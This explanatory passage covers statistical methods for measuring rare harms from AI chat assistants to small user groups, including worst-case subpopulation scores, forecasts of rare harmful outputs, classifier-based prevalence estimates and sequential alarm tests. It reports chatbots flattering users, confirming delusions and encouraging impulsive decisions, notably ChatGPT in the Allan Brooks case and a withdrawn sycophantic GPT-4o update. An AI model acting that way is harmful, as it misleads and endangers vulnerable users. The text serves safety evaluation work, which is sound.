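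CVaR is informative only if the evaluator calculates it on *conditional risk*, the expected harm for cases with given characteristics. For a chat assistant, evaluators can estimate this risk by sending the same message many times and counting the harmful replies, or by predicting harm from what they know about the users. Graded severity scores also avoid the collapse because they can take many values, but a bad score may still reflect one unlucky reply.

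### SHARP and the tails of eleven models

Supporters of CVaR argue that two models can have similar averages and very different worst cases. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) tested this on eleven language models, using 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims.

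The researchers combined the four scores into a measure that they call cumulative log-risk:

log-risk = −[ln(1 − bias) + ln(1 − unfairness) + ln(1 − ethics) + ln(1 − unreliability)]

Very high scores weigh heavily in this sum. Four scores of 0.1 together give a log-risk of about 0.4, whereas a single score of 0.9 gives 2.3. The researchers compared each model's average log-risk with its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 prompts).

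According to the paper's abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but the results for the eleven models contain no such pair. The closest example in the text is Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an average of 0.46 and a CVaR of 3.50, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average of 0.45 and a CVaR about 8% higher, at 3.78. Ranking the models by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by average, except that these two swap places. From best to worst, the models' averages differ by a factor of about 14, but their CVaRs differ by a factor of only about 5.

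SHARP is therefore weak evidence that averages hide bad tails in current models. It doesn't rule out that averages hide harm to small groups of users, because its tail consists of prompts rather than people. The prompts are mainly in English and about Western societies, and each model answered each prompt only once. A user group whose questions are missing from the 901 prompts has no effect on either number.

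The rankings seem fairly robust. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test, but leaving out any one judge barely changed the order. Only about 80% of model pairs had clearly different CVaRs, so Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers rather than relying on exact ranks. A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer, which may be a different kind of failure.

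### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, offer a way to calculate CVaR on conditional risk for people. The evaluator chooses a set of characteristics Z, such as age, language and type of request, and a minimum group size α. The *worst-case subpopulation performance* is the highest average loss in any group that makes up at least α of the population and that someone could define using Z:

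W(α) = the supremum, over all groups defined on Z with a share of at least α, of the group's average loss

(A supremum is the least upper bound, which here is in effect the maximum.)

Although there are infinitely many such groups, the worst one is easy to construct. The evaluator calculates the conditional risk for every value of Z, ranks people by it, and takes from the top until the group reaches the required size. Any other group of that size would replace someone in this group with a person whose risk is lower or equal, so W(α) is the CVaR of the conditional risk. This method covers combinations of characteristics, including ones that no list or tree search would have reached.

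#### How to estimate it

The evaluator never observes conditional risk and has to predict it. If the same data served to find the riskiest people and to measure their risk, the result would be too high, as with the worst-group score. Li and colleagues keep the two steps apart:

1. Divide the cases into several parts, for example five, and set one part aside.
2. On the other four parts, train a model to predict the loss from Z, and find the cutoff that separates the highest fraction α of its predictions.
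3. In the part set aside, average the highest fraction α of the predictions.
4. For the cases there that lie above the cutoff, add the average difference between the actual loss and the predicted loss.
5. Repeat this for each part and average the five results.

Suppose the part set aside holds 10,000 conversations and α is 5%. The model predicts an average harm rate of 24% for the 500 riskiest, but 135 of them, or 27%, are harmful. The correction therefore adds three percentage points, raising the estimate to 27%. Prediction-powered inference corrects an AI judge in the same way.

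In large samples, the correction makes ordinary confidence intervals valid even if the prediction model improves slowly as data is added. But it doesn't fix errors in how the model ranks people. If the model overlooks some of the riskiest people and selects safer ones instead, the corrected figure is a valid estimate of the average for the wrong 500 people, and it will be lower than the true worst case.

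Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a finite sample, but the bound is looser for smaller groups. It grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction being measured, so it is five times as wide for the worst 1% as for the worst 5%.

#### A certificate for group size

Evaluators sometimes find it easier to agree on an unacceptable harm rate than on a group size. They can then look for α*, the smallest group size at which the worst-case score is still acceptable. Every group that is at least that large and can be defined using Z has an acceptable average score.

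In the example where 5% of users face a 30% risk, the worst-case score for groups of 5% or more is 1% + 1.45%/α. With a limit of 5%, α* is about 36%, because a hypothetical group of that size that included everyone at high risk would reach the limit, even though only 5% of all users face the high risk. To protect groups with 1% of users, the developer needs an α* of 1% or less. In this example, that would require either a safer assistant or a limit of 30%.

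#### Two tests on real data

The first test of the method used 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between people. Li and colleagues compared four models that predict the dose and defined groups using every available characteristic, including genes and existing illnesses. They set the subpopulation size α to 5% because patients aged 50 or over in the least common racial category made up about that share. At that size, the error in the worst subpopulation was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, both on average and in the worst subpopulation.

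The second test checked whether the worst-case score predicts accuracy on later data. Four models classified satellite photographs by the type of building or land use, and their accuracy on photographs taken up to 2013 was almost equal, at 59% to 61%. A model built on CLIP, a system trained on 400 million images with captions, had the best worst-case score, but another model had the best average loss. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%. On those from Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%. The model with the best worst-case score on older data was therefore also the most accurate on later data, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the test covered only four models and one dataset.

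#### When nobody measured the trait that matters

The guarantee covers only groups that can be defined using Z. Suppose the 5% of users at high risk are in a mental-health crisis, and Z contains only age, which in this example is unrelated to who is in crisis. Every group defined by age, however small, then has an average risk of 2.45%. The worst-case score is therefore 2.45% for every α, and the system gets a perfect certificate for any limit above that.

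If Z only partly identifies the users in crisis, the measure shows only part of the harm. For example, if Z includes a sign of distress that 10% of users show, including everyone in crisis, the risk for users with that sign is 15.5%. The measure therefore also gives a risk of 15.5% for the worst 5%, about half the true figure.

The satellite test shows the effect in real data. Li and colleagues first defined groups by facts such as place, date and cloud cover. When they added the true type of building or land use, every model's worst-case score became much worse. The models and photographs were the same, so the first grouping had hidden a weakness in certain categories.

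Adding more variables to Z does not solve the problem either. If Z contained enough detail to determine whether each conversation was harmful, every conditional risk would be 0% or 100%, and the score would equal the average risk divided by α. The choice of Z determines where the score falls between these extremes, so an evaluator should fix Z before seeing the scores and publish it with them. The favourite-colour experiment described earlier shows that the relevant trait can be an unlikely one.

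### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

An assistant can also produce harmful replies so rarely that a test of ordinary size contains none. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from a test hundreds of times smaller than the deployment.

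The method starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This conditional risk is informative even when every reply in the test was harmless. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 is much more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion, although both would probably pass the test.

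*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one reply per request can miss many harmful answers. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around their safety training. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of requests harmfully, so a test using only that reply would have rated them equally safe. After 10,000 replies to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

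#### How the forecast works

Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. It implies that the upper tails of many different distributions come to have one of three shapes. The method assumes the shape called Gumbel, after converting each elicitation probability p to a score:

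score = −ln(−ln p)

If the assumption holds, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises linearly with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p falls by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the highest probability is 0.1%. Then −ln p is 9.2 at n = 100 and 6.9 at n = 1,000, so the factor is 0.75.

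| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

#### How accurate it was

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making the substance. Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training.

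The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the test had 900 queries and the deployment 90,000, this rose to 86%. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer more likely to release an unsafe model.

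The researchers also forecast the chance that a deployment of up to 500,000 queries would produce at least one harmful output. That chance could be high even when no single query was especially risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

These results are limited because the main experiment saved computing time by measuring the probability of one particular sentence for each substance, not of every harmful reply. Angell and colleagues identify this reliance on hand-made substitutes as the method's weakness, and they developed a way to estimate a query's overall risk with 10 to 20 times fewer replies than simple repetition needs. Jones and colleagues did run a smaller experiment with repeated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The largest deployment they could check was also tiny compared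 with the billions of queries that popular assistants receive.

#### When a small group asks different questions

The forecast assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. This assumption is the forecast's main weakness when the harm is to a small group.

Suppose a group sends 0.1% of all queries, and its questions are unusual enough that each has a 5% chance of getting a harmful reply. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the group sends 100 and receives about five harmful replies. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of including none of its questions. When that happens, the ten highest scores all come from other users' queries, and the line fitted to those scores describes only how risk grows among those users' queries. Nothing in the test would show that the line is wrong.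 A test written by the developer could be worse, because it may leave out the group's questions.

Groups may face different risks even when they ask about the same subjects. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. People who write in a dialect, a second language or short fragments often word ordinary questions differently from other users.

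An evaluator can fix this by making a separate forecast for the group, which means collecting a few hundred of its real questions, fitting the line to those alone, and extending it to the number of queries the group is likely to send. This takes more effort than drawing a random test, but the forecast doesn't have to extend as far because a small group sends fewer queries. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make the test realistic, though here the trial would have to include enough members of the group.

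### Whether a bad score means a bad system

The strongest criticism of worst-case scores is that they may identify the groups with the hardest cases rather than the groups the system treats badly. Pfohl and colleagues found this pattern in their hospital data. With few exceptions, the groups in which more patients died had higher losses, whether they divided patients by age, sex or race.

This is partly because the study measured loss with cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction more the less probability it gave to what actually happened. About 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that assigned each patient the death rate of their age group would have an average loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. The difference in death rates alone would therefore make the older group's loss about four times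 as high. Yet, as noted earlier, the real model's AUC was the same in both groups.

One remedy is to subtract the loss due to the outcome rate alone and compare what remains. For a chat assistant, an evaluator could similarly rank groups by how much more harm they suffer than their matched controls.

The adjusted score discounts harm in difficult conversations, even though dangerous advice is no less harmful to a person in crisis because the conversation is difficult. The raw harm rate shows where people are getting hurt, while the adjusted score better indicates where the system does worse for one group than for others. If only the raw score is bad, the developer may still need to restrict the product for that group, even though no better model is available.

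The criticism about noise is also correct, but it applies mainly to uncorrected scores. Even a corrected score is imprecise for a group of 20 people, so evaluators who report the worst group's score should also report the group's size and the score's uncertainty interval.

The worst subpopulation in Li and colleagues' method may also not be a real group, since its members may share nothing except a high predicted risk. The researchers accept that the score can be too cautious. These problems matter little if the aim is to limit how badly any group could fare, but if someone has to explain or repair the harm, the evaluator needs to read the riskiest conversations and look for a pattern.

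Developers also shouldn't expect training a model on the worst-case score to solve the problem. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on five prediction tasks. They also tried training a separate model for each group and using training data with equal numbers from every group. These methods rarely did better than ordinary training on all the data. When they divided patients by age, some of the worst-case methods made predictions less accurate, particularly for younger patients. They concluded that improving predictions further for a group may require more data about its members or information that makes their outcomes easier to predict.

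## Measuring rare harms among the users of a deployed system

Test scores can show how badly a system might treat someone. After deployment, the developer also needs to know how many users the system harms. The evidence is in a log of far too many conversations for anyone to read, nearly all of them harmless.

### From a log of conversations to a rate

Developers can turn the log into a rate in five steps:

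1. Define the harmful event, the period, and whether to count people, conversations or messages.
2. Screen the log, or a large random part of it, with a cheap classifier that flags conversations that may be relevant.
3. Draw a random sample of flagged conversations and another of unflagged ones, so that the estimate includes cases that the classifier missed.
4. Have people judge the sampled conversations, or use a stronger language model whose judgments people have checked.
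5. Weight each judged conversation by the number it represents, and correct for known errors.

A classifier can find people in distress from their messages alone, but it has to read the assistant's replies to show whether the assistant helped or harmed them. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's replies.

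### When most flags are wrong

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
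|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Other users | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| All | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.16% of users, and about 39% of those flags are correct. Most are wrong because the 0.1% false-positive rate applies to nearly everyone, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 700 people. A developer who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would report more than twice the true figure.

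This example classifies each user once. A classifier that reads messages one at a time has many chances to be wrong about the same person. If someone sends 50 messages in a week and each has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5%, assuming the errors are independent. Heavy users could then look more distressed simply because they write more.

#### Correcting for known errors

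Let r be the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The flagged share q combines correct and false flags:

q = r × prevalence + f × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, a 1978 formula for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives 0.07%, as it should. But the result is very sensitive to f. The table shows what an evaluator would conclude from the same flagged share under slightly different assumptions about specificity.

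| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.126% |
| 99.90% | 0.070% |
| 99.88% | 0.048% |
| 99.85% | 0.014% |
| 99.80% | −0.041% |

A mistake of 0.05 percentage points can nearly double the estimate or almost eliminate it. Sensitivity matters much less. If the evaluator assumed 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 0.079%.

Most developers would need to do a great deal of checking to measure specificity this precisely. Among 10,000 users known to be fine, the classifier would wrongly flag about ten. The uncertainty in that count alone would give the prevalence a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 0.14%. With 100,000 such users, the interval would narrow to about 0.05% to 0.09%.

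Reviewing the flagged users takes less work. If people check a random 400 of them and confirm 39%, the share of all users whom the classifier correctly flagged is between about 0.055% and 0.071%. This estimate excludes the cases the classifier missed. A review of 10,000 unflagged users would probably find one missed case or none. If it found none, up to 0.03% of users could still be missed cases, so the total, including correctly flagged users, could be as high as about 0.10%.

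### Sampling risky items without inflating the rate

Pinterest has used a similar approach every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy.

Existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system draws a probability sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times its score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance. A language model then judges the sampled items, and the estimate is:

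rate = sum of (views × violation ÷ selection chance) / sum of (views ÷ selection chance)

Here "violation" is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. For a chat assistant, each conversation could count as one view. Dividing by each item's chance of selection keeps the oversampled risky items from inflating the rate, as the weights do in a stratified sample. Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label with this method as with sampling by views alone.

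Inaccurate risk scores can still give the right estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, although the confidence interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores also makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. A few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated each estimate.

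The language model also mislabels some content. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, then with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it flags are false, so the team tunes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives. As a rule of thumb, the team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. It estimates the model's error rates on a random part of the same sample, because a hand-picked validation set may be easier or harder to label than real content.

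One daily sample also gives separate rates for countries, parts of the site and other segments. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's rate between two weeks. For a segment with 1% of the labels, the smallest detectable change would be about ten times as large, at 50% to 65%.

For rarer violations, a day's sample may contain no cases. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) faced this problem at Facebook with violation rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, they report an upper bound on the rate that accounts for both sampling and labelling errors.

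Pinterest's rate counts views, not people. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring *user reach*, the share of daily users who saw at least one violation, by sampling users first and then their views. They leave the details to future work. An evaluator looking for concentrated harm would need both the rate and user reach.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

The best-known estimates for a chat assistant come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). More than 170 clinicians helped the company with the work. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how common three kinds of conversation were and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the replies.

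| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Acceptable replies on hard test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

(OpenAI compared the update with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. One user can appear in several rows.)

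OpenAI counts a user if at least one of their messages in the week shows the signs, so the user rates are higher than the message rates. For psychosis or mania, the user rate is seven times the message rate. This means that about one in seven of these users' messages shows signs if they send as many messages as everyone else, or about one in 21 if they send three times as many. The same comparison doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

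The share of users counted also depends on the length of the period. A weekly figure of 0.07% would also be 0.07% a year if the same people appeared every week, but about 3.6% a year if different people appeared each week. OpenAI did not publish figures for longer periods.

OpenAI also did not publish its classifiers' error rates or confidence intervals, so outsiders cannot repeat the correction described above. It acknowledged in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It also warned that small differences in method can change the estimates significantly and that future figures may not be comparable with these. If a later estimate were 0.04%, readers could not tell whether fewer people were in crisis or OpenAI had tightened its definition. Pinterest deals with this problem by periodically relabelling old samples under new policies.

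#### What the improvements mean

OpenAI reported the improvement in real use only as a percentage reduction and did not publish the starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 20% to 7% of these conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%.

Scores on hard cases can't be used to estimate the missing rate. OpenAI chose more than 1,000 conversations for each test because they were likely to produce bad replies, and said that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The improvement was also larger on the psychosis and mania test, where unacceptable replies fell by 89% (from 73% to 8%), than in real use, where they fell by 65%.

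The company also used the same guides to train the model and to measure its progress. If a guide leaves out some kind of harm, the model may not learn to avoid it, and the measurements won't show it.

As a more independent check, clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the update, depending on the category. But they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement could be chance, especially if they rejected few replies. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If they each rejected a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time, which is not much lower than the actual rate.

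### Distress in the log and harm from the assistant

News reports soon converted the percentages into numbers of people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million expressed suicidal intent. These figures estimate how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Some distress would appear in the logs of any product this popular. Platformer noted that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

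To estimate harm from the number of users in distress, an evaluator needs to know what share of them received a harmful reply, which OpenAI has not published. If 2% of the 560,000 did, that would be 11,200 people a week, and if 20% did, it would be 112,000.

Even that calculation could miss harm, because it evaluates each reply separately. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 at 29. She had told a therapist persona on ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her family and her real therapist. The chatbot advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number, so a reviewer might have judged that reply acceptable. Her mother believes that talking to the chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in people who could have helped. One case can't establish this, but if it is true, the harm came from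 months of use rather than from any single reply.

#### Later figures and outside checks

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer prevalence estimates. In August 2026, NPR still used the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning, multiplying it by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people. This calculation assumes the rate had stayed the same for almost a year, although both the users and the model had changed.

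Newer results come mostly from tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's recent models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers also found improvements. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions.

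Another outside test, by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, was less favourable. The group used more than a dozen accounts to test whether ChatGPT's version for teenagers alerts parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The alerts often came late or not at all, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI replied that the safeguards can take hours to activate and that much of the testing may have finished too early. The group said that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. If 12 valid tests produced no timely alerts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of timely alerts would be 22%, so the dispute is mainly about whether the tests were valid.

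Outsiders can test a model this way, but without access to the logs they can't measure how often users encounter its failures. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) attributes much of the lack of knowledge to company secrecy. OpenAI has added mental-health tests to its pre-release review, but the software developer Simon Willison complained that it disclosed very little about what those tests contain.

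### Measuring harm without reading the conversations

The people whose conversations matter most for measuring rare harms may also be the least willing to have a stranger read them. Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. It prompts its models to leave out private details, discards small clusters, and uses a model to check the cluster descriptions for any private details that remain.

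*Clio* sorted 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations into the right categories, and a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on 5,000 conversations, *Clio* reports finding no private information in the final output. But the tool offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* studies attacks that are a reason for caution.

Clio's definition of private information also covers anything that could identify a small number of people, such as a village of 100. This safeguard can therefore remove the details that an evaluator of small groups wants. Counting cases is easier than describing them, because a classifier can check the whole sample for a known condition and report only the total.

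The study of Claude conversations mentioned earlier did this for conversations from one week in December 2025, and tried to distinguish potential harm from actual harm. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to remove irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because the assistant had confirmed a delusion.

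The researchers then looked for signs that users had been affected. In 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, the user had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message the assistant had drafted and later regretting it.

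Those rates are less certain than the narrow interval implies, because it covers only sampling error. The first model missed about 10% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe". Sharma and colleagues think the rate of actual harm is probably higher, since people may not return to tell the assistant what happened. False positives could instead make the estimate too high, as they can for any event this rare.

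The average also hid large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

Protecting privacy limited what the researchers could measure. They studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person over several weeks. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to study trends using 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of these with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users or a change in who leaves ratings.

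### Why an A/B test can pass a harmful update

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the new or old version of a system, so it can separate harm caused by the update from distress that users already had. But developers usually compare averages, such as the share of replies with a thumbs-up. If 0.07% of users are at risk, a test with 100,000 users on each version includes about 70 at-risk users per version. An update that doubled the share of them harmed, from 5% to 10%, would harm three or four more people, while the average would depend almost entirely on the other 99,930 users.

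OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how good test results can outweigh other warnings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

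Before the launch, the standard tests looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It relied on the positive results and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

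The episode is better evidence that OpenAI measured the wrong thing than that an average hid harm to a small group, because the company did not report which users the update harmed or how many. Splitting the thumbs-up ratings by group might not have helped, because people can like replies that harm them. In ratings of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-ups than average. Users who had acted against their own values gave fewer, probably because many regretted it. Ratings may therefore reflect only the harm that users recognise.

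OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy, to block releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models before release. Volunteers may spot a change in tone, but few are likely to be in crisis.

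#### Testing for harm to the group

An A/B test can look for harm to a small group directly, but it has to be large. Detecting a rise in the group's harm rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 members of the group on each version. If the group makes up 0.07% of users, the test needs about 620,000 users per version.

The evaluator also has to decide, before the test starts, who belongs to the group. If the new version encourages people to talk about their problems, a classifier will flag more of its users, including many with milder problems. The harm rate among flagged users could then fall even if the new version harms more people. Labeling users based on their conversations from before the test avoids this bias, but it misses people whose crisis began during the test.

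The evaluator can also compare the share of all users on each version who received a harmful reply, without identifying the group. If harm occurs only within the group and the evaluator can recognise it perfectly, this takes about 670,000 users per version, hardly more than before. But if a classifier also wrongly flags 0.1% of users as harmed, the evaluator needs more than 13 million per version. People would need to check the flagged replies, without knowing which version produced them, before the evaluator compared the totals.

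## Raising an alarm when a group's harm rate changes

An A/B test ends after a few weeks, but a group's harm rate can change at any time because developers keep updating the system and new people start using it. Evaluators therefore have to keep checking the group, but an ordinary significance test becomes misleading when they repeat it.

More testing before release can't replace these checks. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) considers two deployments with identical pre-release records, one of which stays safe while the other later harms a rare group. Any rule based only on those records must treat both the same way. If it declines to decide 20% of the time, it will be wrong about one of them at least 40% of the time.

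### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

Suppose an evaluator tests a fresh sample from one group every week at the 5% level, and the harm rate never changes. Over 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Testing 20 groups this way would produce about 52 false alarms a year. Retesting all the data collected so far each week reduces the chance for one group, because the samples overlap, but only to about 32%.

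A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes each test much less likely to detect a real increase. With 40 labelled cases a week and a normal harm rate of 5%, the evaluator could raise an alarm only in a week with at least eight harmful cases. If the harm rate doubled to 10%, about 4% of weeks would have that many, so the average wait for an alarm would be 24 weeks. Most of the delay comes from testing each week's cases without using the data from earlier weeks.

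### Betting that something is wrong

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, applied a better method to fairness audits. An imaginary gambler who doubts that a system is fair bets on each result before seeing it. If the gambler's winnings grow large, the system is probably unfair.

The simplest version checks one group against a known harm rate. To watch for a rise from 5% to 10%, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

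1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. After each labelled conversation, multiply the wealth by the probability of that result at a 10% harm rate, divided by its probability at 5%. A harmful conversation doubles the wealth (0.10 / 0.05), and a harmless one reduces it by about 5% (0.90 / 0.95).
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, the threshold is 20.

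If the harm rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. A gambler who plans to stop at 20 then has an average wealth of at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the evaluator continues and however often they check.

Chugg and colleagues compare two groups directly, so they don't need to know the normal rate. They take one case from each group and multiply the wealth by:

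1 + λ × (result in group A − result in group B)

A result is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The method updates the size of the bet, λ, using only earlier results. If λ is 0.3, harm in group A alone raises the wealth by 30%, harm in group B alone lowers it by 30%, and matching results leave it unchanged. Subtracting a tolerated gap inside the brackets restricts the test to differences large enough to matter.

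Comparing two groups takes more data. With harm rates of 10% and 5%, even the best fixed bet would need about 330 pairs on average. A batch version of the test can use many cases from the larger group at each step, which reduces this number. If a batch contains nobody from the small group, the wealth stays the same.

On credit, census and insurance data, the betting test usually detected unfairness sooner than a conventional test at the same false-alarm rate. Repeating the conventional test without correction was occasionally faster, but its false-alarm rate was above 50%. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, even the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded its limit on false alarms, because it assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter.

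### How long a small group would wait

The wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition. At a true harm rate of 10%, the average growth per labelled case is:

0.10 × ln(2) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

Reaching 20 requires a total of ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 145 cases. (The real average is about a dozen higher, because the last bet usually carries the wealth past 20.)

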